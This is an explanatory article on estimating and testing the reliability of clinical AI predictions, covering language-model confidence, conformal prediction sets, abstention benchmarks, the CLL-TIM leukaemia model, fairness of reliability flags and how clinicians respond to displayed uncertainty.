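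The team also tried 179 biopsies with rare types of tissue that pathologists find difficult. The model alone made 44 errors. With prediction sets, it made three and flagged 143 biopsies, or 80%. None of the sets was empty, although Olsson and colleagues describe an empty set as the typical sign of a case unlike the training data. The system flagged so many biopsies because the model's probabilities didn't clearly favor one diagnosis. When the model gives a wrong diagnosis a high probability, the set contains only that diagnosis. This happened with two of the six biopsies showing Cowper's glands, normal structures that can resemble cancer under the microscope.

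## Getting a usable confidence from a language model

Conformal prediction needs a score for each possible answer, but a language model such as ChatGPT returns text. A doctor who pastes in a patient's notes may get back a paragraph that names pulmonary embolism and gives good reasons for it. The paragraph reads just as smoothly when the diagnosis is wrong. The model calculates probabilities as it writes, but only for which piece of text comes next, and nothing in that process ensures that diagnoses it calls "most likely" are right at any particular rate. A hospital has to get a confidence estimate some other way and then check it against real outcomes.

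### Four ways to compute a confidence

The simplest way is to prompt the model for a diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 100. The model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so diagnoses given a confidence of 80 may not be right 80% of the time. A prompt can also include a request for the patient's risk, which is a different number from the confidence in the diagnosis.

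Token probabilities come from inside the model. A token is a word or part of a word, and before writing each one, the model gives every possible token a raw score. If the prompt lists four diagnoses and asks for a single letter, the developer can take the raw scores for the four letters and convert them to probabilities:

P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c + e^d)

Here a to d are the raw scores for the letters A to D. Scores of 3, 2.2, 0 and 0 become probabilities of 65%, 29%, 3% and 3%. Confidence is harder to calculate for free text, because one diagnosis can be worded many ways. Suppose a model would write "heart attack" 45% of the time, "myocardial infarction" 35% of the time and "pulmonary embolism" 20% of the time. The most likely wording has a probability of 45%, but the diagnosis has a probability of 80%, because the first two terms mean the same thing.

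Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids that problem. The software asks the model the same question, say, ten times, each in a new session. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the answers can differ. If seven of the ten answers name a heart attack, however worded, the agreement is 70%. Someone has to decide which answers count as the same. This is easy for a drug name but hard for a treatment plan.

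The conformal procedure from the previous section can turn one of these scores, usually the token probabilities, into a set of answer options. The number of options in the set then measures the uncertainty.

### Stated confidence after a brain haemorrhage

Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, tested a language model's stated confidence on the records of 216 patients from a Turkish intensive care unit. After an aneurysm bursts and bleeds around the brain, some patients develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to part of the brain, usually between days 3 and 14. The team entered each patient's record into ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Thinking) three times, with the data available on day 1, day 3 and day 5. Each prompt asked for the risk of ischaemia and, separately, for a confidence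 in that estimate.

The model's risk estimates were about as good as those of two experienced specialists. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.75, depending on the day, and theirs were between 0.71 and 0.76. The model's estimates were also fairly well calibrated, although they were somewhat too high by day 5.

The confidence was much less useful. It averaged about 74 when the prediction was right and 73 when it was wrong. Predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong less often than the others, but about a quarter of them were still wrong. For comparison, 60 of the 201 patients with a clear outcome developed ischaemia, so always predicting no ischaemia would have been wrong 30% of the time.

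Recalibration cannot help clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones if the model gives both nearly the same confidence. A hospital could collect past cases, find that predictions with a stated confidence of 75 or more are right three times in four, and show clinicians that figure instead. The figure would be accurate on average, but most patients would get nearly the same one, so clinicians still wouldn't know which predictions to doubt.

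Ay and colleagues also ran 20 of the patients through the model three times. The predicted risks differed by only 3.9 percentage points on average between runs. Agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for the risks and 0.53 for the stated confidence, so part of the confidence was noise. The stable risks also show how agreement can mislead as a reliability estimate because, as with the bootstrap, repetition cannot reveal an error that every run shares. A model with an AUROC of about 0.7 makes many errors, and here it must have repeated most of them almost exactly.

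### Token probabilities and the option to abstain

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) studied token probabilities on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and from AMBOSS, a company that sells study material to doctors. They used 30% of the questions to calibrate prediction sets meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. Each question came in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one in which another language model had removed details needed for the answer, and one with both changes.

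Larger sets were associated with lower accuracy and more abstention, so set size was a useful signal. But removing essential details increased the models' uncertainty much less than adding the option to abstain did. This is worrying because a doctor's notes often lack a decisive test result, and a model should be less certain without it. Larger models, worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning helped little.

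Part of the effect of the added option may be mechanical, since a question with five options allows a larger set than one with four. Abstaining more often is also not always safer, because a model may withhold a right answer to a complete question. Still, a prompt that asks for a diagnosis should also include an option to decline, which is easy to add.

Some models rarely decline to answer, even without a relevant image. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether models classifying mammograms would choose "none of the above" when the mammogram was removed or replaced with a blank image or an unrelated photo. Only InternVL and Qwen chose that option much more often than with the real mammograms. Lingshu did so only for the unrelated photo, and MedGemma hardly ever chose it.

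High confidence can also hide a failure on a single diagnosis. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that three image models detected none of 432 collapsed lungs that radiologists had outlined on X-rays. On another set of X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung, Qwen's average confidence was 97.6% and its accuracy was 50%. Researchers usually summarize this gap with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bands by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each. Qwen's error was 0.476. Lingshu, with 84.1% confidence and 76.7% accuracy, had an error of 0.074.

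The failing models answered "no" every time because the cut-off was in the wrong place. Their decision scores still carried information about which X-rays showed a collapsed lung. A developer who can see the scores can move the cut-off, but a hospital that receives only the word "no" cannot.

### Agreement on cancer treatment

Agreement did better in *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), a study of lung cancer treatment. The models had to read a patient's notes, which averaged about 55,000 characters, and follow an American guideline's decision tree to a recommended treatment. Thirteen oncologists worked out the answers for 121 patients. The best models, GPT-5 and o3, matched the oncologists' treatment in only 36% of cases.

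For each recommendation, the team measured how often the same model gave the same answer in repeated runs and what fraction of the models reached the same path through the guideline. A logistic regression, trained on 70% of the expert-labelled data, turned these measures into a probability that the recommendation was correct. On the remaining 30%, it distinguished correct from incorrect recommendations with an average AUROC of 0.804. Agreement between models was the strongest signal.

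The average somewhat overstates the method's performance because it includes a Llama model that matched the oncologists in only 11% of cases. Unell and colleagues acknowledge that this model's errors were easy to predict and inflated the result. The AUROC for individual models ranged from 0.703 to 0.981. If 0.804 is a simple average of the eight, and the highest is Llama's, the other seven averaged about 0.78. For DeepSeek-R1, the model's agreement with itself gave an AUROC of just 0.582, close to chance. The labels are uncertain too, since two oncologists who reviewed the same 11 patients chose the same treatment for only seven.

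A confidence score with an AUROC of 0.8 still lets through many errors when most recommendations are wrong. If a hospital sets a cut-off that accepts 70% of the correct recommendations, a realistic trade-off at that AUROC is that it also accepts 25% of the incorrect ones. Of 100 recommendations, 36 are correct and 64 are incorrect, so the hospital accepts about 25 correct ones and 16 incorrect ones. The filter raises the share that are correct from 36% to 61%, but 39% of the accepted recommendations are still wrong, so an oncologist would have to check them before following them.

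### Training a model to recognise an incomplete record

A developer can also train the model to judge whether the record supports a diagnosis. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ConfiDx, a set of four open models trained this way on official diagnostic criteria. One criterion for acute liver failure, for example, is no previous cirrhosis. If the notes don't show whether the patient had cirrhosis, ConfiDx should give acute liver failure as the most likely diagnosis, flag it as uncertain and name the missing evidence.

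To create training data, the team marked the evidence for each criterion in real hospital notes. Software did most of the marking, and medical experts checked its work. The team then deleted some of the evidence from half of the notes. The models were trained on about 17,000 notes covering 12 diseases. The team scored how well each model recognised uncertain cases, with 1 as a perfect score. The best model without this training scored 0.06, and the trained models scored between 0.59 and 0.66. The trained models' average fell to 0.50 on notes from a second hospital system and 0.47 on six diseases that were absent from the training data.

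The models were worse at explaining why a case was uncertain than at flagging it. Even the best trained model scored only 0.245 on explanations, so a doctor who follows ConfiDx's suggestion for the next test may order the wrong one. Deleted sentences are also an imperfect substitute for real gaps, which occur because nobody asked a question or a result was late.

A diagnosis can be wrong even when the record is complete. On the six new diseases, the trained models' diagnoses were correct only 26% to 29% of the time. Like a knowledge check, the flag compares the evidence with written criteria, so a hospital would still need a separate estimate of whether the diagnosis is correct.

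Zhou and colleagues also tested five large commercial and open models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on 20 published case reports. The prompt supplied the correct diagnosis and its criteria, so the models only had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. They were right 52% of the time on average, compared with 80% to 90% for the versions of ConfiDx. The sample is small, and the result may not hold for current models.

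In a further test on 200 notes, clinicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing ConfiDx's output. One group became 10.7% better at recognising uncertain cases, while diagnostic accuracy hardly changed.

### Benchmarks that penalise confident errors

Most medical benchmarks count only right answers, so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that abstains. RadLE 2.0, a 2026 radiology benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, also penalizes confident errors. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a model responds to each of 200 cases with either a diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 4, or "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

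Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy, but its main score was at least 230 points lower than theirs. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying cases to hand over to a person. Open-weight and specialised medical models attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

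Models have quickly become more accurate on this kind of test. On the first version, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the best model initially got about 30% of cases right. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini, 45% for trainees and 83% for radiologists.

The scoring rule determines what counts as good abstention. If a right answer earns G points and a wrong one costs L, answering with a probability p of being right brings an average of pG − (1 − p)L points. This is above zero only when

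p > L / (G + L)

A model should answer whenever it is more likely than not to be right if a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, as with high-confidence answers in RadLE 2.0. A hospital that considers a wrong diagnosis four times as bad as a right one is good would want the model to abstain when its chance of being right is below 80%. The model that leads RadLE 2.0 might therefore answer too often for that hospital.

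Equal gains and losses also encourage overconfidence if both scale with the model's stated confidence. A model that is 55% likely to be right then gets its best average score by reporting full confidence. Such a rule discourages wild guesses but doesn't reward distinguishing a 55% answer from a 95% one.

### When the vendor exposes only text

Many hospitals will buy a language model whose inner workings they cannot see. Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study because the company does not release token probabilities for them. This limits the choice of method:

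| Method | What the hospital needs | Works with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A prompt that asks for it | Yes |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Several runs per patient and a rule for matching answers | Yes |
| Agreement between models | Access to at least one other model | Yes |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each answer option | No |
| Conformal sets | A list of options, a score for each and cases with known answers | Only if the score comes from the text |
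| Training on diagnostic criteria | A model it can retrain and annotated notes | No |

Agreement between models has the best evidence so far among the methods that work with text alone, although that evidence comes from 121 patients with one type of cancer. The hospital can follow Unell and colleagues and fit a small regression on its own expert-checked cases. It could add the stated confidence as another input and see whether the predictions improve. If the question is about a future event, the prompt should ask for the patient's risk, and the hospital can test the calibration of those estimates as it would for any other risk model. A hospital with its own computers could also run an open model trained like ConfiDx alongside the vendor's model, to check the same notes for missing evidence.

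Software can build conformal sets from repeated runs by scoring each option as one minus the share of runs that recommend it. If six of ten runs recommend surgery, surgery scores 0.4. An option that never appears scores 1. But if the true answer is missing from all the runs in more than 10% of calibration cases, the threshold for 90% coverage is also 1, and every patient's set contains every option. That could easily happen on a task as hard as the one in CancerGUIDE.

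Text-only access also makes it hard to know which model the hospital has tested. Ay and colleagues could see the label "GPT-5.5 Thinking" but no version number, and they couldn't control how much randomness the model used. The vendor may change the model behind a label, and a regression or threshold fitted to the old model may then be wrong. A hospital can detect some of these changes by regularly rerunning a fixed set of past cases with known answers.

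## Testing whether the estimate finds the errors

A team should test a reliability estimate before any clinician sees it, because an estimate can look convincing and still fail to find the errors, as the language model's stated confidence did in the brain haemorrhage study. The team should use patients whose outcomes it knows and whose data it did not use to build the model or the estimate, or to choose the cut-off for flagging. Ideally these patients come from a later period or another hospital, since the flag will have to work on future patients.

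### Counting errors with and without a flag

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and 150 are wrong. A reliability flag marks 200 of the predictions, including 90 of the wrong ones.

| | Predictions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Not flagged | 800 | 60 | 7.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

The flag finds 60% of the errors, and the error rate among the remaining predictions is half the original rate. A flag that marked 200 predictions at random would find about 30 errors and leave the rate at 15%. But 110 of the 200 flagged predictions are right, so a reviewer will agree with the model on more than half of them. Clinicians will also see the other 60 errors without a warning.

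A larger test measures the error rate more precisely. With 800 unflagged predictions, the 95% interval for their error rate runs from about 6% to 9.5%. If there were only 80, six of them wrong, the interval would run from about 3.5% to 15%, and the team could hardly rule out that the flag made no difference.

### The curve of error against the share kept

Most reliability estimates are scores, so the team has to choose a cut-off. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the procedure for comparing every possible cut-off. The team sorts the predictions from most to least reliable, then works down the list, plotting the error rate among the predictions so far against the share of all predictions kept. In the example, the curve passes through 7.5% when the team keeps 80% of predictions and ends at 15% when it keeps them all. A useless score gives a roughly flat line at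 15%, while a perfect score gives a line that stays at zero until the team has kept 85% of predictions. Machine learning papers call the share kept "coverage", a different quantity from the coverage of a prediction set.

*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) sets a target accuracy and chooses the cut-off that keeps the most predictions while meeting it. This cut-off tends to perform better on the data used to choose it than on new patients, so the team should confirm the error rate on a separate group.

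Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate over all cut-offs. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that a few errors among the most reliable predictions affect this average too much. If the top prediction is wrong, for example, the curve starts at 100%. The paper's alternative, AUGRC, divides the errors kept by the number of all predictions, including those withheld:

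AUGRC = (1 − A) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

Here acc is the model's accuracy, and A is the probability that a wrong prediction has a lower reliability score than a right one, with ties counting half. The flag in the example has an A of 0.74 and an AUGRC of 0.045. A useless flag would have an AUGRC of 0.075, and a perfect one would have 0.011. AUGRC is useful for comparing methods, but a hospital will use one cut-off, and the error rate at that cut-off matters more than the average across all cut-offs.

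### The cheap alternative

The team should always compare its estimate with a simple baseline that takes no extra work, which is to flag the 200 predictions nearest the decision threshold. Suppose this baseline finds 80 of the 150 errors, leaving an error rate of 8.75% among the other 800 predictions. The team's estimate finds 90 errors, so it improves on the baseline by ten.

Even that difference of ten errors may be due to chance. Suppose both flags find the same 70 errors, the elaborate flag alone finds another 20, and the simple flag alone finds another 10. Two equally good flags would split those 30 errors at least this unevenly about one time in ten.

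Flagging patients whose predicted risk is close to the threshold is hard to improve on, because a well-calibrated risk already contains most of the information about errors. With a 50% threshold, patients with risks of 45% and 2% both get the answer "no disease", but the chance that it is wrong is 45% for the first and 2% for the second. In the made-up hospital from the first section, this threshold gives 100 errors among 1,000 patients. Flagging the 200 patients with risks of 30% or 70% finds 60 of the errors and leaves an error rate of 5% among the other 800, compared with 10% overall. A more elaborate estimate can improve on this only by identifying patients whose predicted risk is wrong.

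Comparisons on real data support the baseline. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the usual version for neural networks, which withholds a prediction when the highest class probability is below a cut-off. *probly* (2026) tested many newer methods against a single ordinary network on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The single network was highly competitive, and evidential methods did consistently worse. In the hospital benchmark by Correia and colleagues, the error rate fell steadily from band to band when outpatient predictions were sorted by the model's own probability. The two clustering methods did much worse.

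The baseline is weakest on patients unlike those in the training data, for whom the model can be wrong with high confidence, as in the simulation by Nicora and colleagues. The team should therefore repeat the comparison on patients from a hospital or age group that the training data didn't include.

Many clinical thresholds are far below 50%, which makes unweighted error counts misleading. At a treatment threshold of 10%, most patients just above the threshold will stay well, so nearly everyone classed as high risk looks misclassified. The team can instead weight errors by their harm. A 10% threshold implies that a missed case is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment. The expected harm is then 9p for an untreated patient with risk p and 1 − p for a treated one, which gives 0.18 at a risk of 2%, 0.9 at 10% and 0.3 at 70%. The harm peaks at the threshold, so the simple flag should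 mark the patients with the highest expected harm.

### When the prediction is a probability

A single outcome cannot show that a predicted risk was wrong. Counting wrong yes-or-no predictions does not solve this, because a reliability flag would score better for marking people whose risk was correctly estimated at 50%.

The 2024 paper *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* recommends allowing for other measures of error because accuracy is often a poor measure when one outcome is rare. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for illness, 0 for health). A well-calibrated prediction of 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25, while one of 10% has an average of 0.09. A flag can therefore improve the average score just by removing patients whose predicted risk is near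 50%.

The AUROC has the same problem. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) measures it among the predictions kept. If the made-up hospital withheld every prediction of 10% or 30%, the AUROC among the remaining patients would rise from 0.84 to 0.87, even though all the withheld predictions matched the observed frequencies.

A fairer test compares flagged and unflagged patients who have similar predicted risks. If a flag marks the 50 patients with advanced kidney disease in that hospital's 10% group, the outcome occurs in 40% of flagged patients and 4% of the others, so the predicted risk was too low for the flagged patients. If the outcome occurred in 10% of both groups, this test would give no reason to trust the flag.

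Overestimates and underestimates can still cancel out. If the model predicts a 10% risk for the flagged patients, but half have a real risk of 2% and half have a real risk of 18%, the observed frequency will be about 10% and the predictions will look accurate. The team can check for this by splitting the flagged patients further by age, diagnosis or hospital, but this requires many patients. With 50 flagged patients and a real risk of 10%, the observed frequency could easily be anywhere from 2% to 18%. Estimating it to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 patients.

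### A leukaemia model with a confidence score

CLL-TIM is one of the few models with a reliability estimate that a team has tested, put into a hospital record system and used to select patients for a drug trial. Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL) is a blood cancer that weakens the immune system. Many patients need no treatment at diagnosis, but some soon develop severe infections. CLL-TIM predicts whether a newly diagnosed patient will have a serious infection or start leukaemia treatment within two years. Agius, Brieghel and colleagues built it from the records of 4,149 Danish patients (*Machine learning can identify newly diagnosed patients with CLL at high risk*, 2020). They counted any blood culture as an infection, whatever its result, because doctors order one when they suspect a serious infection.

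The model combines 28 algorithms and uses 84 variables, with up to seven years of history for each patient. Each algorithm gives a probability, and the confidence score is the average of the 28. A score of at least 0.58 means "high risk with high confidence", and a score of 0.28 or less means "low risk with high confidence". Scores in between are low confidence. The team chose these cut-offs because the planned trial required 20% of predictions to be in the first group and 30% in the second.

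On 646 patients the team had set aside, the hazard ratio, which compares event rates in the high-risk and low-risk groups, was 7.3 for the 261 high-confidence predictions and 2.1 for the other 385.

Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, then tested CLL-TIM on more recent patients in a Danish hospital record system. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

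MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct high-risk and low-risk predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.

| Patients | MCC, high confidence only | MCC, all predictions | Share with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease stage and IGHV gene status available | 0.715 | 0.457 | 83% |
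| All 1,099, whatever was missing | 0.500 | 0.289 | 25% |

The first row is based on 31 high-confidence predictions, about four of which were wrong. One more false alarm would lower the MCC by almost 0.1. If those 31 were 83% of the group, the whole difference between 0.715 and 0.457 comes from the other six or so patients. The published 95% interval of 0.712 to 0.719 is far too narrow for so few patients.

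The second row is stronger evidence because it has 276 high-confidence predictions. About 24% of them were wrong. Of the patients classed as high risk with high confidence, 42% had neither an infection nor treatment within two years, so a doctor could not rely on a prediction just because it was rated high confidence.

The share of high-confidence predictions fell to 25% because key variables were missing. The record system lacked the disease stage for 72% of patients and the IGHV status for 91%. Doctors had usually recorded both, but not in a form the software could read. Raising the high-risk cut-off from 0.58 to 0.65 increased the share of high-risk predictions that were correct from 58% to 62%, but reduced the share of events found from 79% to 68%. Agius and colleagues advise testing any such change on new patients.

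CLL-TIM's confidence score is a version of the simpler alternative, because it depends only on how far the average probability is from the middle of the scale. The average discards most of the information about whether the 28 algorithms agree, although the team interprets the score as a measure of agreement. An average of 50% can come from full agreement or from a wide split, as with an ensemble of neural networks. The results therefore support withholding predictions from the middle of the scale, but they do not show that agreement adds anything. To test that, the team could check whether, among patients with similar averages, predictions are worse when the 28 probabilities are more spread out.

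### Confidence as an entry rule for a drug trial

The PreVent-ACaLL trial tests whether about three months of two leukaemia drugs, acalabrutinib and venetoclax, prevents infections better than ordinary observation in people who do not yet need leukaemia treatment. According to the 2020 paper, patients needed a two-year risk of at least 65% and a high-confidence prediction to enter. CHIP's *PreVent-ACaLL Initiation Flowchart* (2021) groups patients who have a high-risk but low-confidence prediction with low-risk patients, and the researchers follow the whole group without offering the drugs.

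This is a reasonable use of a reliability estimate, because the drugs have side effects and a patient wrongly classed as high risk would take them needlessly. The drawback of the rule is that some patients with low-confidence predictions will develop the infections the trial is meant to prevent.

Carsten Niemann, who leads the trial, told ecancer in 2026 that the team had screened just over 500 patients in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. Among patients outside the randomised comparison, 54% of the high-risk, high-confidence group remained free of infection and treatment, compared with up to 95.9% in the lower-risk groups. High-risk patients also did worse when confidence was high than when it was low. This shows that the score still ranked patients correctly in new countries and during the COVID pandemic. But more than half of the high-risk, high-confidence patients were not randomised,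 because they declined or a doctor decided against it, and they may differ from those who were.

Evidence on whether the drugs help is still limited. *Preventing Infections with Acalabrutinib Plus Venetoclax* (Liu, 2025) summarises an early report on 15 randomised patients, in which the drugs lowered levels of inflammatory proteins and may have restored some immune function. The trial planned for 50 participants and has finished recruiting, according to ctis.eu's *PreVent-ACaLL* entry, which lists no results. Niemann said in the 2026 interview that the randomised results were still to come.

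The trial's results will not settle whether the confidence rule was a good idea. The trial randomises only patients with high-confidence predictions, so it cannot show whether patients with low-confidence predictions would have benefited just as much.

### How a flag can widen the gap between groups

A flag that halves the average error rate may barely help the patients for whom the model is wrong most often. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example belong to such a group. The flag still marks 200 predictions, 90 of which are wrong.

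| | Patients | Error rate before | Share of errors flagged | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group | 100 | 30% | 6 of 30 (20%) | 29% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 13% | 84 of 120 (70%) | 5% |

The gap between the groups grows from 17 to 24 percentage points, although the average looks excellent.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in five image and text datasets. One contained 156,848 chest X-rays, used to test how well a network detected fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. As the network abstained more, its average accuracy rose, but its accuracy in the worst-performing group sometimes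 rose slightly and sometimes fell.

On a dataset of sentence pairs, withholding half the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell steadily as more predictions were withheld. Results were similar when random dropout, instead of the model's own probability, was used to choose which predictions to withhold.

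Abstention can lower accuracy in a group if the model is confidently wrong about that group. Suppose a network misses the fluid in 60 of 100 patients without a tube. Its confidence is low for 20 of the 60 errors and for 30 of the 40 correct answers. Withholding those 50 low-confidence predictions leaves 40 errors and 10 correct answers, so accuracy drops from 40% to 20%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric confidence distributions, abstention lowers accuracy in any group where the model is wrong more than half the time before it abstains.

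They also provide a benchmark for judging a flag. The benchmark flags the same total numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, but picks them at random regardless of group. In the example, the flag leaves 40% of all errors and 87% of all correct predictions unflagged. Applying those shares to the smaller group would leave 12 errors and 61 correct predictions, an error rate of 16%. The group's actual error rate among unflagged predictions is 29%, so the flag works much worse for this group than for the others. Real systems did substantially worse than this benchmark on the worst groups in their datasets.

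A team should report four figures for every group: the original error rate, the share of patients flagged, the share of errors flagged and the error rate among unflagged patients. The share of patients flagged can mislead on its own. The flag marks only 16% of the smaller group, compared with 20% of everyone else, and someone might mistake that for good news. Teams also need to check more than age, sex and ethnicity. Jones and colleagues defined each group by the true answer together with a possible shortcut, such as fluid without a tube, and a comparison of men with women would have missed these groups.

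The most promising remedy is to fix the model before adding the flag. When Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the error in the worst-performing group, abstention improved accuracy in every group, although a small gap remained on the X-rays. This training requires group labels, which a hospital may not have.

### Watching the flag rate after launch

It takes two years to find out whether a CLL-TIM prediction was right, but a hospital can count the low-confidence predictions on the first day. In the original test, 40% of predictions had high confidence, compared with 25% after the move to the new record system. That drop was large enough for a count to reveal the missing variables long before the outcomes were known. Agius and colleagues planned to check every three months for falling performance and for changes in the patient data. These checks have since become more important.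 In a December 2025 interview, VJHemOnc's *Data-driven hematology*, Niemann said that doctors now see the predictions automatically in a record system covering half of Denmark.

The hospital should decide in advance how large a change needs investigating. If it expects to flag 20% of 400 patients a month, the number of flags will usually be between 64 and 96. A month with 120 flags needs an explanation, such as a new laboratory system, a change in referrals or a variable that has stopped arriving. Separate counts for each site and patient group are also useful, because an increase in one can hide a decrease in another.

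Predictions can get worse while the flag rate stays normal or falls. If the software starts reading a blood test in the wrong units, it may give many patients risks near 0% or 100%, and a flag that marks predictions close to the threshold will then mark fewer of them. The hospital therefore also needs to check a random sample of unflagged predictions. Checking becomes harder once doctors act on the predictions. If a doctor gives a high-risk patient preventive antibiotics and no infection follows, the prediction will look like a false alarm, so the hospital has to record the treatment alongside the outcome.

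## What clinicians do when shown a reliability estimate

A reliability estimate that identifies most of a model's errors helps patients only if clinicians treat doubtful predictions differently from sound ones. Displaying the estimate improves their decisions if it leads them to reject more wrong predictions without rejecting more right ones. If they reject more of both, they have only become more cautious, and they lose the benefit of some correct predictions. The pilot study with nurses showed that asking clinicians how much they trust a prediction isn't enough to tell which has happened.

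### More caution about right and wrong advice

Pharmacists check that the pills in a bottle match the prescription before a patient gets them. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 American pharmacists to do this on screen by comparing a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference image and accepting or rejecting the drug. Each pharmacist did 100 checks alone and 100 with advice from a neural network. Fifteen pharmacists, chosen at random, got plain advice, which showed whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other 15 also saw a histogram of the network's predicted probabilities from 50 runs with random dropout.

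Pharmacists made the right decision in 91.3% of checks without help, 93.1% with the histogram and 94.2% with plain advice. Accuracy was slightly lower when the uncertainty was shown than when it was hidden, but the paper concludes that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice. When the network approved a wrong drug, pharmacists rejected it 83.3% of the time with the histogram and 76.7% with plain advice.

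Only two of the 100 checks tested this. The 15 pharmacists in each group made two decisions each, or 30 per group, so the percentages correspond to 25 and 23 correct decisions. If the histogram had no effect, chance would still produce a gap of at least two decisions about three times in four. Everyone also saw the same two images, so the result might not hold for other pills.

The same calculation for all four kinds of advice gives these approximate counts:

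| The network's advice | Right decisions with plain advice | Right decisions with the histogram | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a wrong drug | 23 of 30 | 25 of 30 | +2 |
| Rejects a correct drug | 195 of 240 | 207 of 240 | +12 |
| Rejects a wrong drug | 303 of 330 | 317 of 330 | +14 |
| Approves a correct drug | 893 of 900 | 847 of 900 | −46 |

Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made pharmacists doubt the advice, so they rejected more drugs to be safe. This fits three of the rows, but not the cases where the network wrongly rejected a correct drug. In those cases, the pharmacists with the histogram rejected fewer drugs than the others, perhaps because they could see that the network was unsure. With only 15 people in each group, both explanations are uncertain, and one or two very hesitant pharmacists could account for most of the 46 extra rejections of correct drugs.

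Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often each situation occurs. The team filled 24% of the bottles wrongly and chose images so that the network was right only 79% of the time, although its normal accuracy is 98.46%. In a real pharmacy, the network would correctly approve a correct drug in nearly all checks. An average American community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so if the 5-point gap persisted, the histogram would cause about 60 unnecessary double-checks a week. Those could be worth doing to stop a few dangerous mistakes, but two test images are too few to show how many the histogram would stop.

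Pharmacists with the histogram also decided faster. When the network correctly rejected a wrong drug, they took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for those with plain advice. The extra information didn't seem to slow them down, though they were about seven years younger on average than the other group.

### Trust that follows agreement

Displaying an AI system's confidence can also leave clinicians' trust unchanged. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 116 clinicians classify images of skin lesions as melanomas or moles, first alone, then with an AI system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis, an explanation and the system's confidence. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with all three. The last increase could be due to chance.

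| | High-confidence predictions | Low-confidence predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, confidence hidden | 6.74 | 6.67 |
| Trust in the AI, confidence shown | 6.95 | 6.96 |
| Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnosis, AI confidence hidden | 7.54 | 7.47 |
| Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnosis, AI confidence shown | 7.82 | 7.69 |

Clinicians trusted the low-confidence predictions as much as the high-confidence ones, even when they could see the system's confidence. They were slightly more confident in their own diagnoses when the system's confidence was high, but most of that gap was present even when its confidence was hidden. Displaying it widened the gap by only 0.06 points. The paper reports a significant gap with the display and a nonsignificant one without it, but this does not establish that the two gaps differ.

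Trust depended far more on agreement than on the system's confidence. It averaged 7.55 when the clinician and the system gave the same diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not. The confidence may have had so little effect because a dermatologist already distrusts a diagnosis she disagrees with, and one that matches her own looks right to her however unsure the system is. Agreement is a reasonable sign of reliability, but it fails when the clinician and the system make the same mistake, which is when a low confidence would be most useful.

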